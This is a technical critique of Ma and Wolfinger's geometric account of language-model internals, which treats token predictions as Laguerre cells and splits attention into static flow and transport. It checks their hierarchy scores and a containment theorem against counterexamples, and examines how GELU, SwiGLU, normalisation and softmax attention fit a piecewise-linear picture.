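A more basic mismatch is also present, because the classifier separates one point per word, whereas the exact test described earlier concerns whole cells. Ma and Wolfinger call the points an empirical surrogate for that test. But points can be easy to separate even when the cells around them are not, so the experiment does not establish whether the categories are separable.

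### Does the diagram contain a hierarchy?

Distance between two centres can show that "dog" and "animal" are related, but it is the same in both directions and so cannot show which is the broader term. Ma and Wolfinger therefore add the weights and define the degree to which token j dominates token k as

domination(j → k) = ν_j − ν_k − ‖c_j − c_k‖²

For " Dogs" in Phi-2, the score placed "puppy", "furry" and "barking" among the narrower terms and "Pets", "mammalian" and "Animals" among the broader ones. Distance alone did not separate the two groups. The broader terms are convincing, but among the three narrower ones only "puppy" names a kind of dog.

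Swapping j and k in the formula changes the score by twice the difference between their weights, so their order depends on the weights. Without an output bias, a token's weight is a quarter of the squared length of its unembedding vector, so the token with the longer vector counts as the broader one. Broader tokens may really have longer vectors in trained models, but vector length may also reflect other properties of a word, such as how often it occurs. Ma and Wolfinger do not report a ranking by length alone, which would be a useful control.

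In their larger test, they counted a word such as "dog" as a kind of "animal" if the score from "animal" to "dog" was higher than the average score from "animal" to a set of random background tokens. The table gives the share of correct decisions, with the share for their random control in brackets.

| Model | Animal | Plant | Event | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.73 (0.51) | 0.88 (0.52) | 0.72 (0.52) | 0.59 (0.51) |
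| Pythia-70M | 0.92 (0.54) | 0.90 (0.54) | 0.56 (0.54) | 0.45 (0.54) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.57 (0.58) | 0.61 (0.58) | 0.75 (0.57) | 0.65 (0.58) |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.96 (0.48) | 0.95 (0.46) | 0.98 (0.47) | 0.95 (0.46) |

The results are uneven. Gemma-3-270M scores at least 0.95 everywhere, while the much larger Gemma-2-2B does no better than its random control on animals. Pythia-70M falls below its control on cognition.

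For comparison, Ma and Wolfinger report scores between 0.34 and 0.57 for Lattice Geometry, mostly close to chance. They did not have the attribute table that Xiong's method uses, so they replaced the attribute directions with principal components, the directions along which the concept vectors vary most. They acknowledge that this may explain the weak result. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that the Laguerre score beats a lattice built from labelled attributes, for which Xiong reports much better figures on other models.

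Subtracting the background average also cancels the weight of "animal", which was supposed to show the order, because that weight appears in both terms. The remaining difference is positive if "dog" is both closer to "animal" and lower in weight than the background tokens, or if an advantage in one outweighs a disadvantage in the other. Related words would often pass this test even if neither were a kind of the other. A stronger test would check that "animal" dominates "dog" but not the reverse, and would include unordered pairs such as "dog" and "wolf".

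### A positive score does not mean containment

Ma and Wolfinger also state a theorem: if the domination score from j to k is positive, the cell of k lies inside the cell of j. The toy model is a counterexample, again by our own calculation. Token A has centre 0 and weight 4, and token B has centre 1 and weight 0, so

domination(A → B) = 4 − 0 − (0 − 1)² = 3

B's cell is everything above 2.5 and A's is everything below, so B's cell is neither empty nor contained in A's. This contradicts the theorem, according to which B's cell should lie inside A's.

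The proof wrongly generalizes from B's centre to the whole of B's cell. At B's centre, squared distance minus weight is at its minimum for B, but A's value there is lower still. This doesn't make A's value lower throughout B's cell, because A's value also changes with z and is larger than B's beyond z = 2.5. The proof cannot be repaired, because the cells of a partition do not overlap. One cell can lie inside another only if it is empty.

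Writing out the centre and the weight shows that domination(j → k) equals the logit of j minus the logit of k at k's centre, c_k. A positive score means that c_k lies on j's side of the border between j and k. But c_k is half of an unembedding vector, and there is no reason to expect a real prompt to produce a final vector there.

The sign of the score also depends on more than the model's predictions. When we added 4z to both logits in the toy model, its predictions stayed the same, but the centres became 2 and 3, with equal weights. The score from A to B is now −1, so A no longer "dominates" B. The accuracies in the table may still reflect some pattern in how training arranges unembedding vectors, but they cannot show that one concept's cell contains another's.

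### Carrying the labels backwards

None of these problems affects the use of cells as labels, because a label depends only on which logit is highest. Ma and Wolfinger label a hidden vector from an earlier layer with the Laguerre cell it reaches after passing by itself through the remaining layers. For now, we assume those layers are piecewise-linear.

They illustrate this with a small ReLU network with two inputs, twelve hidden units and three classes. The hidden units cut the input plane along twelve straight lines, and the class borders, traced back to the input, add bent lines. Each piece has the colour of the class that the network assigns to it.

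Their formal definition is less careful than this picture, because it gives each linear region one label even though points in the same region can end in different cells. In the three-unit network from the previous section, the output is x + y wherever x and y are positive and their sum is below 1. Suppose this output is the logit of token A, and token B has a constant logit of 0.25. The points (0.2, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.1) lie in the same linear region and have the same activation pattern. The first gives A a logit of 0.5, so its label is A, while the second gives A a logit of 0.2, so its label is B.

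Cutting each linear region again wherever two tokens tie for the highest logit gives every piece a single label. In this region, the extra border is the line x + y = 0.25. Over the whole plane, the new borders split six of the seven regions in two, which gives 13 pieces. In a language model, the same step divides each region along the borders between all the tokens that have the highest logit somewhere in it. Reading the label of one vector is still easy because it takes only one pass through the remaining layers and doesn't require knowing the borders.

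The cells also lose their simple shape when carried back to earlier layers. In the example, the network outputs 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so both points have the label B. At their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), the output is 1 and the label is A. The inputs labelled B form two separate parts with a band of A between them. Each of the 13 pieces is convex, but the pieces with one label need not form a convex or even connected set. The guarantee that any two concepts are linearly separable therefore holds at the output but not at earlier layers.

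Cutting the regions this way produces pieces that form trees. All the vectors in one piece at a given layer activate the same later units and reach the same final cell, so they all map to a single piece at the next layer, which other pieces may also feed. Going backwards, each piece branches into the pieces that feed it, and a token's cell is the root of a tree that extends back to the embeddings. Ma and Wolfinger describe one such tree for every token in the vocabulary, though a token whose cell is empty has none.

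A vector that moves through the layers alone stays in one tree and keeps one label. In Ma and Wolfinger's illustration, the token "is" by itself begins and ends in the tree of " a". A vector can change trees only if something other than its own computation displaces it, and in a transformer the other tokens do this through attention.

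## How can attention be split into static flow and transport?

A token on its own can attend only to itself, so its attention update is linear. When other tokens are present, the softmax makes the update nonlinear. Ma and Wolfinger therefore assign the update a token would get on its own to static flow and the rest to transport. For now we leave out normalisation and assume the MLPs use ReLUs.

### Why attention is not piecewise-linear

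Suppose a prompt has two tokens, an earlier one with the vector (0, t) and the current one with the vector (1, 0). A head uses the first entry of a vector as its query and the second entry as both its key and its value. The current token then has a query of 1 and a key and value of 0, while the earlier token has a key and value of t. The scores are 0 and t, and the head's output at the current token is

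t × e^t / (1 + e^t)

The variable t appears twice because it is the content the head moves and also determines the weight on that content. At t = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the output is 0, 0.73, 1.76 and 2.86, so equal steps in t add 0.73, 1.03 and 1.10. No stretch of the curve is straight. With a fixed weight of 0.5, every step would add 0.5.

Attention can also be arbitrarily steep. A continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces can't be steeper than its steepest piece. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no such limit. The proof uses a token whose vector is zero. All of its scores are zero, so it attends equally to every position, but a small change to its vector shifts the weights towards some tokens and away from others. The more the other tokens' vectors vary, the more this shift changes the output. Take three tokens with the one-entry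 vectors 0, c and −c, and let each score be the product of two entries. By our calculation, the output at the zero token has a slope of 1/3 + 2c²/3, which is 67 when c is 10 and 6,667 when c is 100.

We infer that attention over all possible inputs cannot be piecewise-linear with finitely many pieces. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out that the slope is bounded for inputs of limited size. This bound grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out finitely many pieces for limited inputs, but the curve in the two-token example does.

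Flat-sided regions can be recovered by holding a head's keys fixed and varying only the query, as in an analysis by Su and Liu that Ma and Wolfinger cite. The keys then divide the space of queries into a power diagram, where each query belongs to the key that gives it the highest score. This diagram shows which token receives the most weight, but a softmax head also mixes in the values of all the others. Ma and Wolfinger consider the softmax hard to approximate with linear pieces, and instead separate the other tokens' influence from the rest of the computation.

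### A single token makes attention linear

With one token there is one score, s, and the softmax turns it into e^s / e^s = 1. The weight is 1 whatever the query and key are. Each head therefore adds h times its value-output map, and the whole attention block computes

A(h) = h + h W_VO

From here on, W_VO is the sum of the value-output maps of all the heads in a layer. Ma and Wolfinger write the same map as one large value matrix times one large output matrix. The two forms are equal because, as Elhage and colleagues show, concatenating the heads' outputs and multiplying by the large output matrix gives the same result as multiplying each head's output by its own block of that matrix and adding the products.

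An MLP block with its residual connection computes M(h) = h + MLP(h), which is piecewise-linear if the MLP's activation function is. In their single-token theorem, Ma and Wolfinger prove that if every MLP in a transformer has a piecewise-linear activation function and the input is a single token, the map from the embedding to the logits is piecewise-linear. So is the map from the hidden vector at any layer to the logits. The proof uses the earlier results about residual connections and stacked layers.

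The theorem also assumes that a token's position does not alter the value-output map. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), the scheme that Ma and Wolfinger consider, satisfy this assumption because they rotate only the queries and keys, which have no effect on a lone token. The theorem also allows constant vectors in the value or output step, since they only make the linear map affine. The formulas leave out normalisation, and the theorem does not cover smooth activation functions, so whether it applies to a real model depends on how much difference those two components make.

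All the region borders in this single-token model come from the MLPs, because A is the same affine map everywhere. Attention affects the borders only by changing where they lie when we trace them back to the block's input vectors.

The first token in any prompt to a decoder-only model is a real case of the theorem. The causal mask stops it from attending to later tokens, so it follows static flow through all the layers. For a later token, static flow is hypothetical. We take the token's hidden vector from a run on the full prompt, so the vector already contains information from other tokens. We then apply A and M for the remaining layers as if the token were alone.

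### What the other tokens change

Let h be the current token's vector and h_s the vector of the token at position s. Ma and Wolfinger define the transport term as

Δ = actual attention update − h W_VO

They leave it in this form. A short derivation of our own shows what it contains. For a single head, with a_s as the weight on position s and W as that head's value-output map, the actual update is the sum of a_s h_s W over all positions up to the current one. The weights add up to 1, so we can also write the static update h W as the sum of a_s h W over the same positions. Subtracting the two sums term by term gives

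Δ for one head = sum over earlier tokens s of a_s (h_s − h) W

The current token drops out of the sum because its difference from itself is zero. Summing over the heads, each with its own weights and W, gives the full Δ. The formula also holds when the values include a bias, as in the attention formula in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021). The weights add up to 1, so the bias adds the same vector to the actual and the static update and cancels in their difference.

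If we write a_self for the weight on the current token, we can split the sum for one head into two parts:

Δ for one head = (sum over earlier tokens s of a_s h_s W) − (1 − a_self) h W

The first part adds context. The second removes some of the token's own contribution, because static flow gives that contribution a weight of 1 and the real head gives it only a_self. A large Δ therefore doesn't prove that information has arrived from other tokens. For example, if a head puts nearly all its weight on an earlier token whose value is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The split still gives this head a static update of h W and a transport term of about −h W, which nearly cancel. Such heads are plausible because a head's weights must add up to 1 even when it has nothing useful to move. Some models include learned "attention sink" tokens to absorb unwanted weight.

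The transport can also be zero when a token attends heavily to other tokens, if their vectors equal its own or differ from its own only in directions that W maps to zero.

For one head, the formula can also be written as Δ = (m − h) W, where m is the attention-weighted average of all the vectors. If the rows of a matrix X are the tokens' vectors and a matrix P holds the attention weights, the head's transport for all tokens is (P − I) X W. The matrix I − P is a graph Laplacian, which compares each node in a network with the weighted average of its neighbours. *Wavy Transformer* (2025) uses the same difference, without the value-output map, to explain why tokens in deep transformers grow alike. If each layer moves every vector part of the way towards its attention-weighted average, the differences between vectors shrink. In a real head, W determines the direction of the move. Δ points from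 h towards the average if W is half the identity matrix, and away from it if W is minus half the identity.

### A two-token example

Let the current token have the vector h = (2, 0) and let one earlier token have the vector (0, 4). The single head gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and its value-output map halves every entry. This gives

actual update = 0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 2) = (0.2, 1.6)

static update = (1, 0)

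Δ = (0.2, 1.6) − (1, 0) = (−0.8, 1.6)

The derived formula gives the same result: 0.8 × ((0, 4) − (2, 0)) × 0.5 = (−0.8, 1.6).

After attention, the real vector is (2.2, 1.6) and the static one is (3, 0). The MLP that follows has one unit, ReLU(y − 1), where y is the vector's second entry. The unit adds its value times (0, 2) to the residual stream. On the static path, the ReLU's input is −1, so the unit adds nothing and the vector stays at (3, 0). On the real path, the input is 0.6, so the unit adds (0, 1.2) and the vector becomes (2.2, 2.8).

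Let the first entry be token A's logit and the second token B's. Static flow gives logits of 3 and 0, which predicts A, while the real computation gives 2.2 and 2.8, which predicts B. In the previous section's terms, transport has moved the vector from A's tree to B's. But right after attention, the real vector's first entry was still larger, so unembedding it there would have given A. Transport moved the vector into a region where the MLP unit is on, and the MLP then moved it across the border between the two tokens' cells.

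This result requires both parts of Δ, the context part (0, 1.6) and the removal part (−0.8, 0). If we add only the context part to the static vector, we get (3, 1.6) after attention and (3, 2.8) after the MLP, and A wins narrowly. If we add only the removal part, the vector ends at (2.2, 0) and A wins easily. So the earlier token changes the prediction partly by taking weight away from the current token, and describing transport only as incoming information would leave this out.

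The two paths differ by (−0.8, 1.6) after attention but by (−0.8, 2.8) after the MLP, because the unit that switched on enlarged the difference. Adding all the layers' transport terms to the end of one long static path therefore does not generally recover the real path. Each layer's Δ starts from the real vector at that layer, which earlier transport has already changed. The other tokens' vectors also come from the real computation, so a single Δ can carry information that those tokens picked up from their own context.

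### Where to add the displacement

For the split to reproduce the real computation, Δ has to come after the layer's static attention map and before its MLP:

h_next = M(h + h W_VO + Δ)

Ma and Wolfinger's description suggests a different order. They first displace h by Δ, which takes it to a new region at the start of the layer, and then send h + Δ on through "exactly the same" piecewise-linear network. That network includes the static attention map, so the vector after attention would be

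(h + Δ) + (h + Δ) W_VO = h + h W_VO + Δ + Δ W_VO

The last term has no counterpart in the real model. In the example, h + Δ is (1.2, 1.6), and the static map multiplies it by 1.5 to give (1.8, 2.4), but the correct vector is (2.2, 1.6). The description could also mean that h + Δ skips the static map and goes straight to the MLP. That reading is also wrong, because (1.2, 1.6) lacks the static update of (1, 0).

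The order can change the prediction. It doesn't in the original example, where the MLP takes (1.8, 2.4) to (1.8, 5.2) and the prediction is still B. But if the earlier token's vector is (0, 3) and the weights stay the same, the correct vector after attention is (2.2, 1.2), which the MLP takes to (2.2, 1.6), so the model predicts A. Adding Δ first gives (1.8, 1.8) after attention and (1.8, 3.4) after the MLP, so the prediction is B.

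One could move the displacement to the start of the layer by replacing Δ with Δ (I + W_VO)^(−1). In the original example this vector is (−0.53, 1.07), and adding it to h and then applying the static map gives (2.2, 1.6). But the inverse does not exist if W_VO multiplies some direction by −1, because the static map then erases that direction and no earlier displacement can restore it. Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that may delete information in a similar way. These heads attend mostly to the current token, and their value-output maps have large negative eigenvalues, so they write a reversed copy of some of what they read.

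We found this mistake by our own calculation. It affects the explanation of transport but not the Geometric Lens itself, because the lens sets Δ to zero in every remaining layer, so where Δ would be added makes no difference. The order does matter for finding the layer at which transport changes a token's label. A valid test sends h + h W_VO and h + h W_VO + Δ through the same MLP and later layers and compares the results.

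### Other baselines give other splits

The equation "actual update = static part + remainder" holds for any static part, because the remainder Δ is whatever is left. The split moves all of the softmax's nonlinearity into Δ without reducing it. Whether the static part is informative about the model depends on the baseline.

Ma and Wolfinger give the token a self-weight of 1. Alternatively, one could use the self-weight that the real head computes or leave out the attention update. The table shows the result of each choice in the two-token example.

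| Baseline | Static part | Remainder | End of static path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-weight 1 | (1, 0) | (−0.8, 1.6) | (3, 0) |
| Actual self-weight, 0.2 | (0.2, 0) | (0, 1.6) | (2.2, 0) |
| No attention update | (0, 0) | (0.2, 1.6) | (2, 0) |

In every row, the static part and the remainder add up to (0.2, 1.6). All three static paths lead to A in this example, but with a different value-output map, the same hidden vector in the same model could get different labels depending on the baseline. Suppose the map turned (2, 0) into (0, 1.5) instead of (1, 0). With a self-weight of 1, the static path would reach (2, 1.5) after attention and (2, 2.5) after the MLP, which predicts B. With a self-weight of 0.2 it would end at (2, 0.3), and with no attention update at (2, 0), both of which predict A.

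Kobayashi and colleagues use the actual self-weight to divide the output of an attention block into a "preserving" part, made up of the residual connection and the token's own share of the attention update, and a "mixing" part from all the other tokens. This division is more natural for measuring how much each token contributed to a particular output, since the mixing part contains only the other tokens' contributions and no removal term. But the self-weight comes from a softmax over the whole context, so the preserving part can change with the other tokens even if h stays the same. It therefore cannot provide a piecewise-linear map that is the same for every prompt.

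Measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues show how far a self-weight of 1 can be from normal operation. In BERT-base, on 992 Wikipedia sequences, an average of 97.1% of the attention weight went to other tokens. This leaves about 3% for the token itself, so Ma and Wolfinger's baseline would make the token's own contribution more than thirty times as large as it is in a head with that average weight. When Kobayashi and colleagues compared vector lengths and included the residual connection and layer normalisation, the mixing part's share was only 18.8%, mainly because the residual connection carries much larger vectors than attention adds. That figure does not measure the size of Δ, which also contains the removal term. BERT also differs from the models that Ma and Wolfinger study, since it reads text in both directions and learns to fill in masked words.

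A result from a decoder-only model suggests that a token's own value plays a larger role. In *Exclusive Self Attention*, Zhai (2026) found that, in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the output of attention tends to point in a similar direction to the token's own value vector, increasingly so in later layers. This is partly because the weight on the current position is relatively high, and partly because the values of different tokens in a sequence tend to resemble one another. Because of this resemblance, even the part of the update that comes from other tokens can repeat what the current token already contains.

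Zhai treats the overlap as wasted capacity, because the residual connection already carries the token's own information to the MLP. His modified attention removes the part of each head's output that lies along the token's own value vector. This raised average accuracy on eight tests of language, knowledge and reasoning by 0.26, 1.03 and 1.36 percentage points in models of three sizes, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters.

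Other researchers have trained models with the transport term's operator, P − I, or its negative. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (Zhang and Papyan, 2026) replaces P with I − P in some or all heads. The change of sign hardly matters, since training can reverse it in the value-output map. In GPT-2-style models of three sizes, prediction was best when every head used I − P. In the largest model, with 1.45 billion parameters, the bits needed per byte of text fell from 0.6850 to 0.6790. *Transformers as Unrolled Inference in Probabilistic Laplacian Eigenmaps* (2025) reports a similar improvement with P − I in a small GPT trained on Shakespeare.

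In a model with only Laplacian heads, a lone token receives no attention update, because its P is 1 and 1 − 1 is 0. The same is true of Zhai's attention, since a lone token's output is its own value vector, which the method removes entirely. For these models, a self-weight of 1 is therefore the same baseline as no attention update. The gains are modest, but they show that a transformer can do without the static part of attention if it is trained that way. They don't show what the static part does in a model such as Phi-2, which had it during training.

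If the static part must be a fixed linear function of h, it can't use the actual self-weight, but it can use any constant. The best-justified constant is 1, because an unmodified model gives a lone token that self-weight. A self-weight of 0 never occurs in a softmax head, whose weights are all positive. Using 1 therefore avoids an arbitrary choice, but the resulting label may not describe what the vector contributes in its actual context.

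### Attention patterns and value-output maps

Elhage and colleagues instead divide an attention head into the attention pattern P, which mixes vectors across positions, and the value-output map, which acts on each vector separately. They write the head as the tensor product of the two. The split into static flow and transport separates the update a token would receive alone from the effect of its context. The value-output map contributes to both static flow and transport, but queries and keys affect only transport.

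The paper also describes a way to make attention linear without removing the context. We run the model once and record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model with only attention layers and no normalisation, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens. Adding MLPs with ReLUs makes the function piecewise-linear, by the same reasoning as in the single-token theorem.

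Static flow is a special case of this procedure, in which the fixed pattern is the identity matrix and every token attends only to itself. With the recorded pattern, the linear version gives exactly the right output for the original prompt. In the two-token example, fixing the weights at 0.2 and 0.8 makes the vector after attention equal to 1.1 times the current token's vector plus 0.4 times the earlier one's, which is (2.2, 1.6), with no Δ to add. But another prompt would have another pattern and therefore another map, and the regions lie in the joint space of all the tokens' vectors. The identity pattern gives one map for all prompts, with regions in the space of a single hidden vector, so each vector can have its own label. However, this map's output usually differs from the real output until we add Δ.

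Neither version predicts how the real model would respond to a changed input, because changing the vectors would also change the recorded weights and Δ.

Static flow could also mislead because it keeps a head's value-output map but discards its attention pattern. In a one-layer model with only attention, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads were mainly copying heads, which tend to raise the probability that the token they attend to will come next. The attention pattern limits this effect, because these heads attend mostly to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one. Static flow makes them attend fully to the current token. We would expect this to raise the current token's score as its own successor, so that a vector at "is" would drift towards another " is". In Ma and Wolfinger's example from Phi-2, "is" flows to " a", so any such effect there is too weak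 to decide the label.

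## Does the decomposition hold for the components real models use?

The single-token theorem assumes that the MLPs use ReLUs and that nothing normalises the vectors. Most current models break both assumptions. GPT models use a smooth activation function called GELU, Llama models use a gated one called SwiGLU, and both families normalise a copy of the vector before each block. Ma and Wolfinger argue that the piecewise-linear picture still applies. Their argument holds in a limited sense for GELU, takes more work for gated units, and fails for normalisation inside the network.

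### GELU as a chain of short segments

GELU multiplies its input u by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u. For large positive inputs this probability is nearly 1, so the output is nearly u, and for large negative inputs the output is nearly 0. The curve between these extremes has no exactly straight segment. GELU differs most from ReLU near u = ±0.75, where the difference is about 0.17.

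A sum of several ReLUs comes much closer. Any connected chain of straight segments that starts at zero on the far left equals

sum over bends t_k of (change in slope at t_k) × ReLU(u − t_k)

If the bends lie on the GELU curve at a spacing of s, the error is at most about s²/10. With 81 bends between −4 and 4, the spacing is 0.1 and the error is at most about 0.001.

Ma and Wolfinger apply the idea to a whole feedforward network F. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a large enough ReLU network can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded set. They use it to replace each smooth activation function with a ReLU network of its own, which turns F into a piecewise-linear network F̂ with

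‖F(x) − F̂(x)‖ < ε for every input x in a dataset D

They call this relaxation "ε-effective" with respect to D. They control the error only on a dataset because many possible input vectors don't correspond to any real text. Errors in an early layer pass through every later layer and can grow along the way, so the early activation functions may need a finer approximation.

Ma and Wolfinger say that F̂ is guaranteed to preserve the classification of every example in D, but this holds only if the approximation error is small enough relative to the gap between the two highest logits, a condition they leave out. Suppose those logits are 3.0 and 2.9. If the approximation lowers the first by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06, they become 2.94 and 2.96, and the second token now has the highest logit. An error of up to ε per logit can close a gap of up to 2ε, so the predictions are guaranteed only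 if ε is less than half the smallest such gap in D. If ε instead bounds the Euclidean length of the whole error vector, it can be as large as about 0.7 times that gap.

A finite dataset without ties has a smallest gap, so a suitable approximation exists. But one new prompt on which the model nearly ties can break the guarantee, and near-ties occurred at every model size in the measurements on six models described earlier.

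The condition also barely constrains the linear regions. On a finite dataset, each activation function receives finitely many distinct inputs. If its piecewise-linear approximation meets the smooth curve at each of those inputs, F̂ agrees exactly with F on the whole dataset. Between neighbouring inputs, the approximation can be a single segment or a zigzag of twenty, which changes the linear regions but leaves the error at zero.

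A GELU network therefore has no linear regions of its own, only those of whichever approximation someone chooses. Ma and Wolfinger's claim that a trained model uniquely determines the partition of the space at each layer is true of ReLU networks, but a GELU model determines only which vectors lead to which token.

The choice of dataset also matters because static flow sends a vector from the middle of a prompt through the later layers without its context, so the activation functions there may receive numbers that never occur in a normal run. To explain static flow, F̂ would have to be accurate on those paths too.

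### Gated units multiply two functions

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, gives the formula for the gated unit in Llama 3, which in row notation is

SwiGLU(x) = Swish(x W) ⊗ (x Z)

where W and Z are weight matrices, ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish(u) = u / (1 + e^(−u)). GeGLU, the variant in Gemma models, has GELU in place of Swish.

Replacing Swish with ReLU does not make such a unit piecewise-linear. If the gate receives x and the other factor is y, the unit outputs xy wherever x is positive. It gives 1 at (1, 1) and 9 at (3, 3), so a linear function would give 5 at the midpoint (2, 2), but the unit gives 4. The boundary at x = 0 is still flat, but the function is quadratic where x is positive. The next layer's gates then switch where a quadratic equals zero, usually along a curved boundary, and each of its units multiplies two quadratics.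 Without normalisation, ten such layers can produce polynomials of degree 1,024.

A ReLU network can still approximate the product, because

u z = ((u + z)² − (u − z)²) / 4

and short segments can follow each square. If both factors lie between −10 and 10, 400 segments per square keep the error of the product below 0.001. Outside that range the error grows without limit, since a finite chain of segments cannot keep up with a square. Ma and Wolfinger list SwiGLU simply as another smooth activation function. Their proposition can cover it, but only if the ReLU network replaces the multiplication too.

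The same argument applies to attention. Softmax attention is also continuous, so a large enough ReLU network can approximate it on a bounded set of inputs. Approximation therefore doesn't justify keeping the gates in the piecewise-linear part while moving attention's effects into a transport term. A better reason is that an MLP acts on one token's vector at a time, so its output is defined even without the other tokens.

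### Normalisation is harmless only at the end

RMSNorm divides a vector by r, the root mean square of its entries. When RMSNorm comes just before a bias-free unembedding, this division does not affect labels, because it scales all the logits by the same positive factor and so preserves their ranking. The learned scale factors can be merged into the unembedding matrix.

An output bias spoils this. The border between two tokens then consists of the vectors h with

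w · h + c r = 0

where w is the difference between the tokens' unembedding vectors and c the difference between their biases. Since r is proportional to the length of h, these are the vectors at one fixed angle to w, which form a curved cone unless c is zero. LayerNorm often includes a learned shift, and the unembedding turns that shift into a constant for each token, with the same effect. Otherwise LayerNorm behaves like RMSNorm, since subtracting the mean is a linear step.

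Inside the network, where only the copy is normalised, a lone token's attention block computes

h + h A / |h|

where |h| is the length of h and A is the value-output map times a constant. Let A be the identity matrix. The block then takes (3, 0) to (4, 0) and (0, 3) to (0, 4). An affine map would take the midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), to (2, 2), but the block takes it to about (2.21, 2.21).

This holds beyond the example. Suppose h A / |h| equalled some affine function h B + c throughout an open set, however small. Lengthening h slightly leaves h A / |h| unchanged, so h B must be zero on the set, which makes B zero. Then h A = |h| c. The left side is linear in h, but the length of a vector with two or more entries is not, so c and A must both be zero. The block is therefore affine on an open set only if attention adds nothing.

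Ma and Wolfinger acknowledge that RMSNorm is not affine, but say that it leaves each vector in the region where the preceding computations put it. This is true in the sense that RMSNorm does not change which earlier units are on or off. But within a linear region, the rest of the network must also act as one affine map, and the block above is not affine on any open set.

The borders of later units also curve. Let h = (x, y), and choose A so that the first entry of the block's output is x + y/|h|. A ReLU unit in the next layer that takes this entry as input switches where the entry is zero. This border passes through about (−0.79, 1), (−0.91, 2) and (−0.95, 3), whereas a straight line through the first two points would reach (−1.03, 3).

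Even the length of a middle vector can affect its label. Suppose the block adds (0, 1.5) to any vector that points along the first axis, and the two entries of the result are the logits of tokens A and B. The vector (1, 0) becomes (1, 1.5), so its label is B. If the vector is doubled to (2, 0), the block outputs (2, 1.5), and the label changes to A. Changing a vector's length is guaranteed to preserve its label only after the last block.

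If h moves sideways by a tenth of its length, a linear approximation of its direction is off by about 0.5% of a unit vector; if it moves sideways by its full length, the error is about 41%. A single affine map can therefore be fairly accurate near one vector, but not across the range between two quite different ones.

In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu (2026) exclude LayerNorm and RMSNorm from their exact model because neither is generally piecewise-linear. They add that normalisation becomes affine if its statistics are fixed independently of the input.

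### Attention at zero temperature

Su and Liu study what happens to attention when the softmax becomes infinitely sharp. They introduce a temperature τ and give key j the weight

e^(s_j/τ) / (sum over all keys of e^(s/τ))

where s_j is the key's score. With the usual scaling of the scores, ordinary attention has τ = 1. For the scores 0, 1, 0, 3 and 1 in the example about France, the highest-scoring token gets a weight of 0.73 at τ = 1, 0.96 at τ = 0.5 and practically 1 at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the head picks one key and ignores the rest.

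They prove that, for fixed keys, this choice follows exactly the power diagram of queries mentioned earlier. The centre for key k_j is the key itself, and its weight is ‖k_j‖². The proof takes one line of algebra, because

‖q − k_j‖² − ‖k_j‖² = ‖q‖² − 2 q · k_j

and the smallest value on the left therefore belongs to the key with the highest score. Everywhere inside a cell, the head returns the same value vector. Its output is constant within each cell and generally jumps at the borders, whereas a ReLU network is continuous.

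With several heads, the diagrams lie on top of one another. For N tokens, one head gives at most N cells and H heads give at most N^H. With 512 tokens and a width of 512, one head gives at most 512 cells, while eight heads with the same total number of parameters give at most 512^8. Over L layers, the maximum number of regions grows like N^(HL) if there are fewer heads than entries in each vector. As with the formulas for deep ReLU networks, this maximum requires specially chosen weights, and trained weights may produce far fewer regions.

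The cells have flat sides only in query space and only while the keys stay fixed. Su and Liu point out that in a full attention layer, queries and keys both depend on the tokens' vectors, so the inequalities that define the cells are generally quadratic. This is true even when all the other tokens are fixed, because a token also attends to itself, and its score for itself is quadratic in its own vector.

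At ordinary temperatures, part of the picture is still exact. The softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the key with the most weight and the borders where two keys tie are the same at every temperature. Su and Liu also bound the distance between the head's output and the winning key's value. If the winner leads every other key by at least δ, that distance is at most

D (N − 1) e^(−δ/τ)

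where D is the largest distance from the winner's value to any other token's value. The bound is useful only when the lead is large. Among 1,000 tokens at τ = 1, the factor multiplying D falls below 1 only once the lead exceeds about 6.9. With a lead of 2 it is 135, which is no information, since a weighted average can never be further than D from the winner's value.

Su and Liu say that attention at a positive temperature is generally not affine on any open set, and so not piecewise affine. Their region counts describe only the zero-temperature skeleton. Gu and colleagues build a three-layer transformer that approximates a layer of maximum operations as closely as desired, but they choose its weights for that purpose. Their result does not show that a trained transformer is piecewise linear.

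In *The Geometry of Thought*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) make a stronger claim about the same limit, that a head's output becomes the maximum over all keys of score plus value. They conclude that a stack of layers searches for the best path through the tokens. In their proof, they correctly show that the output approaches the value of the highest-scoring key, but then wrongly equate that value with the maximum of score plus value. For example, if two keys have scores 0 and 1 and values 5 and 0, the output approaches 0, the value of the second key, while the maximum of score plus value is 5. Su and Liu obtain a formula of this kind only for the logarithm of the output, in an auxiliary model whose values grow as the temperature falls. The path-finding conclusion therefore does not follow for standard attention, even at zero temperature. Alpay and Senturk acknowledge that real transformers work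 at finite confidence.

### Freezing the network at one input

Another method is exact and needs neither ReLUs nor a limit, but it works for only one input at a time. Elhage and colleagues made attention linear by recording the attention weights and holding them fixed. Golden does the same to every other nonlinear component. Each of these components multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input, and Golden holds that factor at its value from the original run.

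| Component | Output | Frozen factor |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | x / r | r |
| GELU | u × probability below u | the probability |
| Swish | u × 1/(1 + e^(−u)) | 1/(1 + e^(−u)) |
| SwiGLU | Swish(x W) ⊗ (x Z) | Swish(x W) |
| Attention | weighted sum of values | the attention weights |

With these factors frozen and no added constants in the layers, the whole network is linear in its input embeddings. The final hidden vector y becomes

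y = x_1 J_1 + x_2 J_2 + … + x_n J_n

with one matrix J_i for each input token. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns.

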